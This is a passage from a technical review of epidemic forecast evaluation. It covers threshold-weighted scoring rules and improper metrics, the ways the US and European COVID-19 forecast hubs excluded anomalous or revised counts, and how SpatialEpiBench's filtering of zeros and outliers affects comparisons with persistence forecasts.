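where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of at most $z$ cases, and $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if at most $z$ cases occurred and 0 otherwise. For each $z$, the squared term is a Brier score for the event "at most $z$ cases". The ordinary CRPS adds up these Brier scores for all values of $z$, and the twCRPS only for those above $t$. Every week still counts, including weeks in which the forecaster expected an outbreak that never came.

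In the earlier example, a warning sign is followed by 100 cases with probability 0.4 and by 10 cases otherwise. The table compares three forecasts, with a threshold of 30.

| Forecast after the warning sign | CRPS, outbreak weeks only | twCRPS, all weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of 100, otherwise 10 | 32.4 | 16.8 |
| Certainly 10 | 90 | 28 |
| Certainly 100 | 0 | 42 |

If forecasts are scored only on outbreak weeks, a forecaster who always predicts an outbreak gets the best score. Under the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS), that forecaster ranks last and the honest forecast ranks first.

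To calculate this score, an evaluator raises every forecast value and every observed count below the threshold to the threshold, then computes the ordinary CRPS. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) does this for radar images of rain, because differences between values far too low for rain would otherwise dominate the score. The same step works for the WIS, so forecast hubs could apply it to the quantiles they already collect.

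The twCRPS treats artefacts in almost the opposite way to logarithms. With a threshold of 30, a forecast of exactly 100 cases receives a penalty of 70 if a lost report appears as a zero, compared with 100 under the ordinary CRPS. A false zero in a week with fewer than 30 cases doesn't change the scores of forecasts that also stay below 30. But a backlog of 1,000 cases still gives the forecast of 100 the full penalty of 900, so evaluators who use this score need to correct backlogs first.

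The score also ignores everything a forecaster predicts below the threshold. Someone who forecasts 29 cases every week in a county that never has more than 5 gets a perfect score. The score is proper but not strictly proper. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), which uses such scores as training objectives, therefore combines weighted and unweighted versions. The paper also illustrates how emphasizing extreme outcomes can make forecasts more accurate for those outcomes but less accurate for common ones.

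Most applications of the twCRPS so far are in weather forecasting. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) used it to compare an AI weather model with a conventional high-resolution one. Epidemic forecasters seem to have used it little, but some calculate a Brier score, which the CRPS integrates over all thresholds, at one or more outbreak thresholds. *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* drew 1,000 samples from each forecast and counted the share above each of four thresholds. One threshold was the usual monthly level over the previous five years plus two standard deviations. *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control* also used four thresholds, for districts of the Mekong Delta.

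A Brier score is easy to explain to a health department that has to decide whether to act. However, two forecasts that put the same probability above the threshold get the same score, even if one predicts a small outbreak and the other a very large one. The threshold should be fixed before the forecast period, as the five-year level is, because a threshold calculated from the whole series depends on the outbreaks the forecasts are supposed to predict.

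*Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions using Lasso Vector Autoregression* (2026) emphasises growth by weighting each error by the observed rise in cases since the week before, with no weight for weeks when counts fall. This makes the evaluation improper. Suppose there are 100 cases this week and 50, 120 or 200 next week, with equal probability. The mean is 123, but the outcomes have weights of 0, 20 and 100, so a forecast of 187 has the lowest expected weighted squared error. For weighted absolute error, the best forecast is 200. A forecaster who always expects rapid growth would do well on these metrics. Weighting by the rise in the weeks before the forecast would avoid the problem.

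### Emphasising high counts in single-number forecasts

The direct counterpart of the twCRPS for median forecasts is the absolute error after raising any forecast or observed count below the threshold to the threshold. With a threshold of 30, forecasting 10 cases when 100 occur gives an error of 70.

The same trick fails for squared error. After the warning sign, raising the low outcome from 10 to 30 changes the mean from 46 to 58, and forecasters would do best to report 58. Lerch and colleagues had seen no obvious way to emphasise extremes in single-number forecasts without creating such incentives. Taggart found one by splitting the squared error into a part for low values and a part for high values, each of which still favours an honest report of the mean. For a forecast $f$, a count $y$ and a threshold $a$, the part for high values is

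$$S_a(f,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if both are below } a,\\ (y-f)^2 & \text{if both are at least } a,\\ (y-a)^2 & \text{if } f<a\le y,\\ (f-y)^2-(a-y)^2 & \text{if } y<a\le f.\end{cases}$$

The third line covers missed outbreaks and the fourth covers false alarms. The penalty for a false alarm is the usual squared error minus the squared error of a forecast exactly at the threshold.

With a threshold of 30, a forecast of 46 scores 54² = 2,916 if there are 100 cases and 36² − 20² = 896 if there are 10. If these outcomes have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the forecast's expected score is 0.4 × 2,916 + 0.6 × 896 = 1,704.

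| Forecast after the warning sign | Squared error, outbreak weeks only | $S_{30}$, all weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 2,916 | 1,704 |
| 10 | 8,100 | 1,960 |
| 100 | 0 | 4,620 |

The mean of 46 now has the best score. But with a threshold of 50, forecasts of 46 and 10 would tie because both are below it. A forecaster who honestly reports the mean can give a number below the threshold even when an outbreak is quite likely, so a threshold chosen to mark a severe outbreak may be too high to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Taggart also allows weights that rise gradually and never reach zero, which avoids exact ties.

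Splitting the error at a threshold can reveal differences that don't show in the total. In 10,000 simulated cases, two forecasting systems had mean squared errors of 4.14 and 4.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the error was split at a threshold of 10, the first system scored 3.53 above it and 0.61 below, while the second scored 1.36 above and 2.65 below. A user who mainly cares about high values should clearly prefer the second system.

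$S_a$ can also be interpreted as proportional to the total loss across many users who each act, for example by opening an extra ward, if the forecast exceeds their own threshold. Only users with thresholds above $a$ are included. A user makes the wrong decision when the threshold lies between the forecast and the count, and the loss grows with the distance between the count and the threshold. Evaluators who know when hospitals open extra wards can use this to choose $a$.

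### The metrics of two benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 use quite different metrics. Panja and colleagues evaluate only single-number forecasts. *IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates 23 quantiles with a normalised WIS (NWIS), which is the WIS divided by the observed count.

| | EpiCastBench | IDOBE |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 40 datasets, 8 diseases | 10,799 outbreaks, 13 diseases |
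| Single-number forecasts | MASE, SMAPE, mean absolute error, RMSE | Mean absolute percentage error, normalised squared error |
| Quantile forecasts | None | NWIS |
| Divides by the observed count | No (SMAPE divides by its average with the forecast) | Yes, for percentage error and NWIS |

EpiCastBench keeps the zeros but runs into the problems described above. Panja and colleagues omit SMAPE for one dengue dataset from Malaysia, and MASE for the longer forecasts of COVID-19 in Chile and Canada, because they say the many zeros in the test period make the values unstable. That explanation fits SMAPE, but the denominator of MASE uses only training data, so a likelier cause there is regions whose counts rarely changed during training. The paper's main result is that two large models pretrained on many kinds of time series, TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest typical errors on all four metrics.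 But none of these metrics measures whether a model gave adequate warning that an outbreak was possible.

NWIS can, in principle, handle large and small counts without deleting them, but dividing by the observed count makes it improper, as Bosse and colleagues warn for scaling of this kind. In the earlier case, 100 cases follow the warning sign 80% of the time and 10 cases follow it otherwise. The honest forecast has a median of 100 and an 80% interval from 10 to 100. Its expected WIS is 12, compared with 72 for a forecast that rules out an outbreak and reports 10 for all three values. After division by the observed count, the expected scores are 0.77 for the honest forecast and 0.72 for the other, so the forecast that rules out an outbreak scores better despite the 80% risk. The definition of NWIS also doesn't specify how to score a forecast when the observed count is zero.

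In IDOBE, the best model depends on the metric. Over all four weeks, exponential smoothing, a simple statistical method, has the lowest normalised squared error, 1.3. Two neural networks, N-HiTS and TFT, have the lowest NWIS, 3.3, compared with 5.7 for exponential smoothing. Even 3.3 is surprisingly high, because it means the WIS averaged more than three times the observed count, yet TFT's medians missed by only 61% on average. Very wide intervals in weeks with few cases could produce such a value.

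The choice of weeks in IDOBE also affects the results. Adiga and colleagues cut each series into separate waves after the fact and discard any that last less than 8 weeks, partly to avoid counting brief spikes as outbreaks. This removes some artefacts, but also occasions when cases rose and soon fell again, so a model that treats every rise as the start of a long wave is penalised too little for false alarms. They then report results separately for the weeks before and after the peak, though no forecaster could have known the peak's date at the time. A model that extrapolates growth tends to do well before the peak and badly after it, which may be why exponential smoothing did best before the peak and TFT after it.

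To compare outbreaks of different sizes with a proper score, evaluators could divide the WIS by the population or by the last count available to the forecaster, or calculate it on the log scale, which needs only the quantiles that IDOBE already collects. *EpiFlow* instead divides one model's average WIS by another's and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all pairs of models. Such ratios are technically not proper, but they rank the models in the same order as the average WIS when all models forecast the same weeks.

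## How forecast hubs have excluded anomalous data

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in a common format, scores them and combines them into an ensemble forecast. Because a hub scores every team against the same counts, one reporting backlog can affect dozens of scores. The evaluations of the US and European COVID-19 hubs handled anomalous counts in different ways, and most checked whether excluding them changed the results.

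### Outliers and revisions in the US data

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, by Ray, Brooks and colleagues, tests ways of building an ensemble from the US hub's forecasts. The main analysis excluded forecasts only where the recorded weekly count was negative. Ray and colleagues kept all other anomalies because they found it hard to define objective standards for what to omit. They then repeated the analysis, excluding outliers and large data revisions.

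They looked at plots of the data and marked negative counts and any others that did not seem to match the local trend. They dropped every forecast of a marked week because they thought forecasting methods should aim to capture the epidemic and not the reporting process. In Texas, for example, they marked weeks when holidays or the winter storm of February 2021 had reduced the number of deaths reported. They also marked a period in October 2021 when the state reported too few deaths and then caught up.

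This rule removes forecasts of the storm week but keeps forecasts made from that week's data. If Texas had recorded 600 deaths that week instead of 1,000, the persistence baseline would have predicted 600 for the following week, and that forecast would have stayed in the average unless the count was later revised.

Ray and colleagues used an automatic rule to classify a revision as large if it changed the count by at least 20 and by at least 40% of either the first or the final value. They dropped forecasts made in the week of a count that later had a large revision, or in the next three weeks, unless the correction had already appeared, because those forecasts started from misleading data.

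They acknowledge that one might expect forecasters to allow for revisions. The rule also depends on corrections that nobody knew about at the time, so it does not meet the independence condition from the section on rankings and could favour teams that treat first reports as final.

Together, the two rules removed 531 of 19,256 combinations of place, date and horizon, or 2.8%. The removed forecasts generally had a worse WIS than the others, but the differences between the ensemble methods were not unusually large in those weeks. The relative performance of the methods stayed the same.

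### A lower threshold in Europe

In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) evaluated a year of forecasts for 32 countries. They called a count strongly anomalous if any later release changed it by more than 5%, and excluded the forecasts of that week and the week after from their main results. The table compares their threshold with the US rule for revisions.

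| First report | Final count | US rule | European rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | Not flagged | Flagged |
| 10 | 25 | Not flagged | Flagged |
| 30 | 55 | Flagged | Flagged |
| 1,000 | 1,030 | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | Not flagged | Flagged |

The European rule has no minimum change, so it flags any change to a count below 20, and one death reported late can exclude a small country's forecasts. The US rule can miss large relative changes in small counts. For example, it accepts a first report of 10 deaths when the final count is 25.

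A 5% revision threshold is workable only where revisions are rare. The COVID-19 hubs used counts by date of report, so a late case was usually added to a later week's count and did not change the earlier one. In the German hospital data that Wolffram and colleagues used, the first release contains about 75% of the final count, so the same threshold would remove nearly every forecast.

Sherratt and colleagues do not report how many forecasts their rule removed. They consider it a valid alternative to score all forecasts against updated data, and do not decide whether forecasters should have to anticipate revisions.

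Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, later rescored the hub's forecasts for five of the countries and mention no such exclusion. Both studies found that favouring models with good past scores did not consistently improve on an equally weighted median. The exclusion therefore probably did not cause that result, although the studies also differed in the countries and methods they compared.

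### Checks on individual models

Ensembles built from the same forecasts tend to behave alike, so comparing individual models is a harder test of whether excluding data changes the rankings. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, by Cramer, Ray and colleagues, compared 28 models of US deaths over 79 weeks, including the hub's ensemble and its baseline. They did not score the 11 negative weekly counts. Excluding outlying and revised counts made little difference to the rankings or to the relative weighted interval score (WIS), which measures each model against the baseline.

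Cramer and colleagues found that the baseline model's largest errors tended to follow weeks in which a state had reported a backlog of deaths, because the model repeated the inflated count. The other models generally showed no unusual errors after such weeks, possibly because their teams had adjusted the recent data.

A backlog can therefore make every other model look better relative to the baseline, without necessarily changing the order of those models. Suppose a model has a WIS of 30 in each of 50 weeks, while the baseline has a WIS of 40 in 49 of them and 340 in the week after a backlog. The model's relative WIS is 0.65 with that week included and 0.75 without it. Across 50 states and 79 weeks, such cases were too rare to matter much.

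Cramer and colleagues also left whole places out of their averages. They dropped American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands from the analysis because the two had only one reported death between them. They usually left out the other territories too, because models often predicted low or zero deaths there accurately, which would have lowered the average error of any team that covered them. Comparing teams only on forecasts they have in common, as the relative WIS does, addresses this problem. They left out the national forecasts because their large scores would have dominated the average, an effect that scoring on a logarithmic scale would reduce.

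In a separate analysis of severe waves in selected states, they avoided states whose death counts had changed substantially after publication. They caution that judging models only at turning points may reward those that regularly predict extreme changes, the forecaster's dilemma described earlier.

For US case forecasts, Lopez and colleagues excluded two negative weekly counts, one in Missouri and one in the US Virgin Islands. They also excluded a zero from Florida in the week ending 27 November 2021, which included Thanksgiving. Filtering by value was safe here because a state of Florida's size could not plausibly have had a week without a case at that stage of the pandemic.

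They then ran two checks. The first dropped every week with a revised count (721 of 4,241, or 17%). The second was the outlier check described in the section on repairs. Neither changed the results much.

The second check may have removed more data than it appears to. Lopez and colleagues report outliers in 686 of 27,489 weeks, or about 3%, but 27,489 is exactly 51 jurisdictions × 77 weeks × 7 days, so they probably counted days. The stability of the result would be more impressive if most of the 686 flagged days fell in different weeks, because the check would then have removed up to 17% of weeks, plus the weeks that followed them.

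However, both checks repeated only one part of the study, a regression that relates each team's WIS to the phase of the epidemic. The regression uses the logarithm of the WIS, which limits the influence of extreme scores. A score ten times the usual size has a logarithm only 2.3 higher. The results would therefore have been fairly stable even if a few anomalies had produced very large errors.

### Why the rankings were stable

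Removing forecasts can reverse a ranking only if those forecasts account for more than the leader's entire advantage. In the study by Ray and colleagues, removing 531 of the 19,256 forecasts (2.8%) could do this only if the removed forecasts favoured the leader, on average, by more than 36 times its average lead across all forecasts.

In the later part of the study, the equally weighted median had an average WIS for cases about 2,000 and 2,400 lower than the two ensembles that gave more weight to models with good past scores. If the rules removed the same share of those forecasts, even the smaller lead would disappear only if the median's advantage in the removed forecasts averaged more than 72,000 cases. For two methods whose average WIS differs by 1, an average advantage of just over 36 would be enough.

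Anomalies also affect the ranking less because the methods are similar. Suppose a backlog raises a week's reported deaths from 100 to 500, and two ensembles had predicted 100 and 110. Their errors are 400 and 390. Both are large, but they differ by only 10, as they would have without the backlog. This fits the finding that anomalies raised the WIS without causing unusual differences between methods.

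Individual models can respond very differently to the same backlog. Ray and colleagues warn that the relative performance of the hub's contributing models may change dramatically depending on whether they are scored against original or revised data. They therefore trained their ensembles only on the data available at the time. Cramer and colleagues' study is better evidence that anomalies seldom affect a long-run comparison of individual models, but the gaps between models were wide in that study too, with relative WIS values from 0.61 to 3.17.

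None of these checks tested the effect of removing real outbreaks. The rules mainly targeted negative counts, revisions and short departures from the local trend, and left most of the large waves in the data. A ranking that stays the same when a few reporting faults are removed could still change if the highest counts were removed.

### Screening out extreme forecasts

An anomalous count can also lead to an anomalous forecast. On 15 February 2021, the available data for Ohio contained a large spike in deaths. The data available a week later spread those deaths over earlier dates. Ray and colleagues show that forecasts made from the data with the spike differed by several orders of magnitude. An ensemble that takes the mean of such forecasts can be badly wrong. If 19 teams predict 100 deaths and one predicts 100,000, the mean is 5,095 but the median is 100. The US hub switched from the mean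 to the median in July 2020, and the European hub did so a year later.

A hub could instead remove outlying forecasts before combining the rest. Ray and colleagues warn that this is difficult when cases can grow exponentially, because no more than two teams accurately predicted the growth at the start of each new wave. When Omicron spread in January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky, a model from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, was one of the few that predicted the rise.

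Teams had also predicted explosive growth in Florida and Texas that did not happen. Those forecasts looked much like the few that proved right about Omicron, so a program that screened out the false alarms could also have removed the correct warnings. Ray and colleagues raise this risk but did not test a screening rule.

Past accuracy is an unreliable guide to which extreme forecasts to keep. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best relative WIS. A few weeks later, as the wave began to wane, it predicted further growth and had the worst relative WIS.

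Using the median carries a milder form of the same risk. If 18 teams predict 100 cases and two predict 400, the median is 100 and the ensemble shows little sign of the possible surge. The mean, 130, is not much better. Ray and colleagues found that median-based ensembles generally gave lower forecasts than mean-based ones. This made the median-based ensembles less well calibrated for cases, where forecasts already tended to be too low. They still preferred the median because the mean sometimes failed badly.

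### Incomplete hospital reports in the current hubs

The current US hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV collect forecasts of hospital admissions. According to the RSV Forecast Hub, all three use weekly admissions reported to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), a CDC system, and their forecasts run from one week before the current week to three weeks after it. For the 2025–26 season, CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, the influenza hub, specified that it would evaluate forecasts against the NHSN count.

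Many hospitals do not report in time. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) listed 26 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as places where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week. The national figure was also below 80%. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* for the week ending 7 November 2026 listed 30 states.

Both pages and CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2025) warn readers that low reporting could affect the validity of the forecasts. These warnings don't set a scoring rule, and it is unclear whether the hubs' evaluations for 2025–26 or 2026–27 make any exception for weeks with low reporting. If they don't, forecasters have to predict how many hospitals will report as well as how many patients they will admit.

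Excluding every jurisdiction below 80% would have removed 30 of the 50 states, as well as the national forecast, in that November week. It would be more practical to score all the forecasts and give separate results for jurisdictions with low reporting. The Flu MetroCast Hub, which collects influenza forecasts for metropolitan areas, planned a pre-registered evaluation for the end of the 2025–26 season. Pre-registration allows organisers to decide on any exclusions before they know which teams would benefit.

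The hubs' timetable also means that forecasters have to account for revisions. NHSN publishes preliminary data on Wednesdays and official data on Fridays, according to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *covid19 forecast hub* repository. Forecasts are due late on Wednesday, so teams have to work from the preliminary figures. FluSight also lets them submit an estimate for the previous week, which is in effect a prediction of that week's count after revision. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a report on recent forecasts, identifies the states with the largest average revisions as the most likely to need substitute values.

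CDC also coordinates forecasts of the percentage of emergency department visits associated with influenza, which is less sensitive to missing hospitals than a count is. If 50 of 1,000 visits are for influenza, the share is 5%. If departments with 40% of the visits stop reporting, the count of influenza visits falls to 30 but the share stays at 5%, as long as the missing departments had a similar mix of patients. The percentage can still mislead in holiday weeks, when people put off routine visits.

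## A benchmark that filters by value

Ray and colleagues excluded 2.8% of the forecasts when they checked their results from the US COVID-19 hub. SpatialEpiBench, a benchmark that Lyu and colleagues released in May 2026 and revised that November, excludes far more. It filters by value, dropping every zero and every value outside interquartile-range limits, both when training models and when scoring them.

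### Models, data and retraining

The benchmark's main purpose is to test whether models forecast better if they know which regions border each other. It has 11 datasets and 11 spatial models. Eight of the models are general, including some from traffic forecasting, and three (EpiGNN, Cola-GNN and EARTH) are specific to epidemics. Their opponents are three simpler methods that treat each region separately:

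- the persistence baseline
- ARIMA, here a regression on the previous value alone
- DLinear, a linear model that separates the trend from the seasonal pattern

Lyu and colleagues retrain each model every eight steps on the latest 100 observations, where a step is a day or a week depending on the dataset. Each model forecasts from the last 12 observations, at horizons from one day to about a month. They choose each model's settings once, using the first training window, and score only single-number forecasts because most of the models produce nothing else.

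This schedule keeps later dates out of training, but it does not recreate the data that forecasters had at the time. *SpatialEpiBench TsFile*, a conversion of the benchmark's data to another file format, shows that the files hold a single value for each region and date. A forecast dated March 2021 therefore starts from counts that may include later revisions. This matters most for the death data, which assign each death to the week it occurred. A forecaster working at the time would have had an incomplete count for the latest week, so the persistence baseline would probably have done worse than in the benchmark.

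Users can apply any of five changes to any model except ARIMA and persistence. One gives the model calendar information, such as the day of the week. Three build in epidemic theory, such as dividing a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The fifth is the filtered loss.

Lyu and colleagues intend the filter to guard against reporting faults, but they also use the filtered metric to investigate why models fail. If a model scores much better without the zeros and outliers, they take this as a sign that it handles sparse and noisy data poorly.

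### How much the filter removes

The table gives the shares of zeros and outliers that Lyu and colleagues report. The last three rows are supplementary datasets.

| Data | Step | Zeros | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, US states | Day | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| COVID-19 cases, Canada | Day | 38.2% | 9.9% |
| COVID-19 cases, Australia | Day | 52.1% | 18.7% |
| COVID-19 tests that are positive, US | Day | 0.7% | 3.1% |
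| COVID-19 inpatient claims, US (smoothed) | Day | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| COVID-19 outpatient claims, US (smoothed) | Day | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| COVID-19 admissions, US Community Profile Report (smoothed) | Day | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Doctor visits for COVID-like illness, US (smoothed) | Day | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| COVID-19 admissions, HHS | Day | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| Deaths from pneumonia, influenza or COVID-19, US | Week | 0.0% | 10.1% |
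| Influenza-like illness, US | Week | 3.4% | 6.5% |
| COVID-19 cases, Italy | Day | 4.5% | 12.2% |
| RSV hospitalisation rates, US | Week | 35.7% | 8.8% |
| COVID-19 cases, US hospital referral regions | Day | 11.8% | 11.1% |

Lyu and colleagues cite an outlier share of 0.7% for normally distributed data. The share in every dataset is far higher, and in 12 of the 14 it is between 6% and just over 12%.

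Shares of this size can arise without any errors in the data. The same rule would remove 9.8% of the values in a lognormal series with a log standard deviation of 1.3, and those values would contain half of all cases. Lyu and colleagues caution that the percentages do not show what caused a zero or an extreme value. For some of the datasets, though, the way events are recorded offers clues, because it makes sudden spikes unlikely.

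In the death data, for example, late certificates fill in earlier weeks and do not create a spike when they arrive. The rule still flags 10.1% of the values, most of which probably come from weeks in which unusually many people died.

The two datasets on COVID-19 admissions have almost the same share of outliers, at 10.0% in the seven-day average and 9.9% in the unsmoothed data. If one-day faults caused most of the outliers, averaging should have changed the share considerably, because it would remove small spikes and make a very large one raise seven values instead of one. Long waves of admissions would produce similar shares in both. The datasets cover different periods, so the close match may be partly luck.

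The data on influenza-like illness fit the same explanation. The rule flags about 30 of the 481 weeks for each US jurisdiction, or between three and four a year, which is about as long as the peak of an influenza season.

### What the shares are shares of

The quartiles for the filtered metric come from nonzero values. Lyu and colleagues note that the outlier shares come from a separate summary of the data, but they do not state whether these shares are percentages of all values or only of the nonzero ones. The two percentages differ little for most of the datasets but a lot for Australia.

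The Australian data cover eight regions for 640 days, or 5,120 values, of which about 2,450 are not zero. No more than a quarter of the nonzero values can lie above their third quartile, so the rule can flag at most about 610 high counts, or 12% of all values. It will flag few low counts, because the lower limit is usually negative. The reported 18.7% is therefore too high to be a share of all values under this rule.

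If the outlier percentage is a share of the nonzero values, it represents about 460 counts, and the filter drops 61% of the Australian data. A training window of 100 days then contains an average of 39 usable targets per region. If the percentage is a share of all values, the filter drops 71% of the data, and the same window contains an average of 29 usable targets per region. In that case, the quartiles in the summary must have come from different data, such as a set that included the zeros. On either reading, a region with no cases for 100 days contributes no targets.

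Many of the Australian zeros are likely to be real. In the sample of values in *SpatialEpiBench TsFile*, the Australian Capital Territory had between two and four cases a day in early April 2020, so a later day with none would not be surprising. Most US states had cases on nearly every day from April 2020 to March 2022, so a zero there usually means that an office did not report. The same rule therefore probably removes mostly false zeros from the US case data and many true zeros from the Australian data.

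Lyu and colleagues also do not specify whether each region has its own limits. Suppose a small region usually has about 4 cases a day, with quartiles of 3 and 5, and a large one has about 150, with quartiles of 120 and 180. Separate limits would be 8 and 270. If equal amounts of data from the two regions are pooled, the quartiles are about 4 and 150, and the shared limit is 369. An outbreak of 40 cases a day in the small region would then stay in the data, although separate limits would exclude it.

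With shared limits, the filter can also remove places merely because they are large. Applied to state populations in the 2020 census, the interquartile-range rule would set an upper limit of about 16 million. If every state had the same number of cases per person, the filter would drop every count from California, Texas, Florida and New York. Separate limits for each state avoid this, but they remove outbreaks from every state instead of mainly from the largest ones.

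### Results before and after filtering

Without any of the optional changes, every model had a larger error than persistence more than half the time. Only a few models came close to it on average. On weekly influenza-like illness, all the models did worse than persistence one week ahead, but some did slightly better than it four weeks ahead.

The hardest baseline to beat depends on the dataset. For influenza-like illness, persistence had an RMSE of 1.08 on the benchmark's scale, while a seasonal forecast, which repeats the value from 52 weeks earlier, had 0.82. For the death data, persistence had 0.58 and the seasonal forecast had 1.09.

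Training with the filter reduced some models' RMSE by more than 20% on some datasets. This is the benchmark's best evidence for filtering, because the ordinary RMSE also counts the errors on zeros and outliers. A few extreme values could plausibly badly distort a model trained on only 100 observations per region. Calendar information also produced gains of more than 20% in some cases, without removing any data. The three changes based on epidemic theory more often produced gains of 5–15%.

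Lyu and colleagues found that none of the changes worked everywhere, and that adding one to a model by default made it worse more often than better. This result covers the changes as a group, so it does not show how often the filter made a model worse.

They then chose the best combination of changes for each model and dataset. This lowered RMSE by an average of 9%, and some models now beat persistence. They describe this as an optimistic setting, because a forecaster would not know the best combination in advance. If users can combine the five changes freely, each model has 32 versions. If the errors of these versions differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3%, the best would still look about 6% better than the average.

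More data can also help as much as a change to the loss. In a test of longer training histories, DLinear was the best method on US state cases, and doubling its history from 100 to 200 days cut its RMSE by about 10%, from 0.914 to 0.818. Doubling the history made no difference on two other datasets and made the best model slightly worse on RSV.

Relative to persistence, many models' errors were 10–25% lower once the metric excluded zeros and outliers. The best versions beat persistence at nearly every horizon on US state cases, but not on every dataset. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the changes may therefore help at some of the times that matter in practice.

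Another of their comparisons gives less support to the idea that zeros make the models do worse than persistence. They grouped the 14 datasets by whether each had few or many zeros or outliers, and divided the models' errors by the error of persistence. A value below 1 means the models did better.

| Datasets | Separate models | Spatial models |
|---|---|---|
| Few zeros (11 datasets) | 1.16 | 1.84 |
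| Many zeros (3 datasets) | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Fewer outliers (7 datasets) | 1.12 | 1.76 |
| More outliers (7 datasets) | 1.14 | 1.59 |

Models came closer to persistence in the datasets with many zeros, and the share of outliers made little difference to the models that treat regions separately. Zeros may still make the models less accurate, since they can also make persistence less accurate and there are only three datasets. But these results are reason to examine the improvement on filtered points more closely.

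Including data on which regions are neighbours did not consistently improve forecasts, with or without the filter. Lyu and colleagues also had an AI system, TusoAI, search for a better spatial model. It tested more than 250 ways of using geography. Its final model beat persistence on six of the 11 datasets, but removing the spatial parts often improved the forecasts.

### What filtering does to persistence

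The filter leaves bad values in place as inputs, which is a particular problem for persistence because it has only one input.

In the series with a one-day holiday gap (100, 100, 0, 200, 100), one-day-ahead persistence forecasts miss the last four values by 0, 100, 200 and 100. If the filter drops the zero and the spike, the last day stays in the average error because its count is correct. But persistence predicts 200 for that day because it repeats the spike. A model that takes 12 days of counts as input can average out the zero and the spike and predict about 100.

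This can decide which forecast ranks first. Suppose the gap falls within 30 days of forecasts. On ordinary days, persistence misses by 10 cases and a smoother model by 12. The smoother model predicts about 100 throughout, so it misses the zero and the spike by 100 cases each.

| Days scored | RMSE of persistence | RMSE of smoother model |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 45.7 | 28.3 |
| Without the zero and the spike | 21.3 | 12.0 |
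| Also without the day after the spike | 10.0 | 12.0 |

The smoother model has a large lead on the filtered metric, but only because of one forecast that started from a bad value. Without that forecast, persistence is better.

The problem grows at longer horizons. At a one-week horizon, the filter keeps the forecasts that start from the zero and the spike, because their targets are ordinary days. It removes the two forecasts that start from good values but have the zero and the spike as their targets.

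The filtered metric combines a model's ability to forecast the epidemic with its ability to cope with bad inputs, so the result can't be taken as evidence that the model forecasts the epidemic better than persistence does. The model might still deserve credit for coping with bad inputs, since real forecasters have to.

Removing true zeros puts persistence at a disadvantage for a different reason. In a region without cases, persistence correctly predicts zero, while other models often predict a few cases. Suppose a region has no cases on 80 days out of 100. On those days, persistence is exactly right and a model is off by 3. On the other 20 days, persistence is off by 10 and the model by 8. Both have an RMSE of 4.5 over all 100 days. Without the zero days, their RMSEs are 10 and 8, so the model appears to be 20% better, even though the zeros removed were not noise.

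Regular closures have a similar effect at horizons of exactly one, two or four weeks. If a state reports nothing every Sunday and twice the usual number every Monday, persistence repeats the value from the same weekday and predicts both days exactly. A model that predicts the daily average misses both, but the filter removes its Sunday errors, and perhaps its Monday errors too.

Removing outliers can also favour the models, because they tend to underpredict the high counts that are removed. Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 10 cases on nine days out of ten and by 300 on the tenth, when cases peak. Persistence is off by 12 on the nine days and by 250 on the tenth. The model's RMSE is 19% higher than that of persistence over all the days, but 17% lower when the peaks are excluded.

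Any of these effects could contribute to the 10–25% improvement. For US state cases, where most zeros are probably false, bad inputs are the most obvious concern. Lyu and colleagues could test this by scoring only forecasts where neither the target nor the latest input was flagged.

They could also let persistence repeat the last value that passed the filter. In the holiday example, persistence would then correctly predict 100 for the last day. But if the filter flagged the 512 in the doubling outbreak, persistence would repeat 256 just as cases were growing fastest.

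### Outbreaks marked with hindsight

The benchmark also reports errors for outbreak periods alone, without removing zeros or outliers. Almost no model beat persistence in these periods, even though persistence never predicts a rise. Most models' errors relative to persistence were higher in outbreaks than overall, by up to 12%.

The researchers marked the outbreaks with LRTrend, a method for finding sharp increases. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) describes how LRTrend fits a regression to the counts in a short window, estimates their growth rate, and calculates how unusual such growth would be. The researchers ran it on the complete series for each region, so an outbreak period is a time when counts are known to have risen, which forecasters could not have known in advance.

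All of the models strongly underpredicted in these periods and slightly overpredicted at other times. Even good forecasts look too low when someone picks out the outbreaks afterwards, so the signed errors alone are weak evidence of a fault in the models.

The comparison with persistence is more damaging. Selecting periods in which cases rose favours any model that predicts growth, with or without good reason. Persistence predicts no growth, yet most of the models still lost to it. They must have predicted too little growth, or forecast so erratically that any growth they predicted did not help. During a month-long outbreak in Missouri around New Year, for example, several models predicted only a small rise, and the forecasts of others reflected the outbreak only when it was nearly over.

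For ARIMA, the reason is partly the form of the model. A regression on the previous value predicts a gradual return to the average. If the average is 100 cases, the latest count is 300 and the coefficient is 0.9, the model forecasts 280 cases for the next day and 196 a week ahead. A model like this predicts a decline whenever cases are above average, so it will miss the later part of any long rise.

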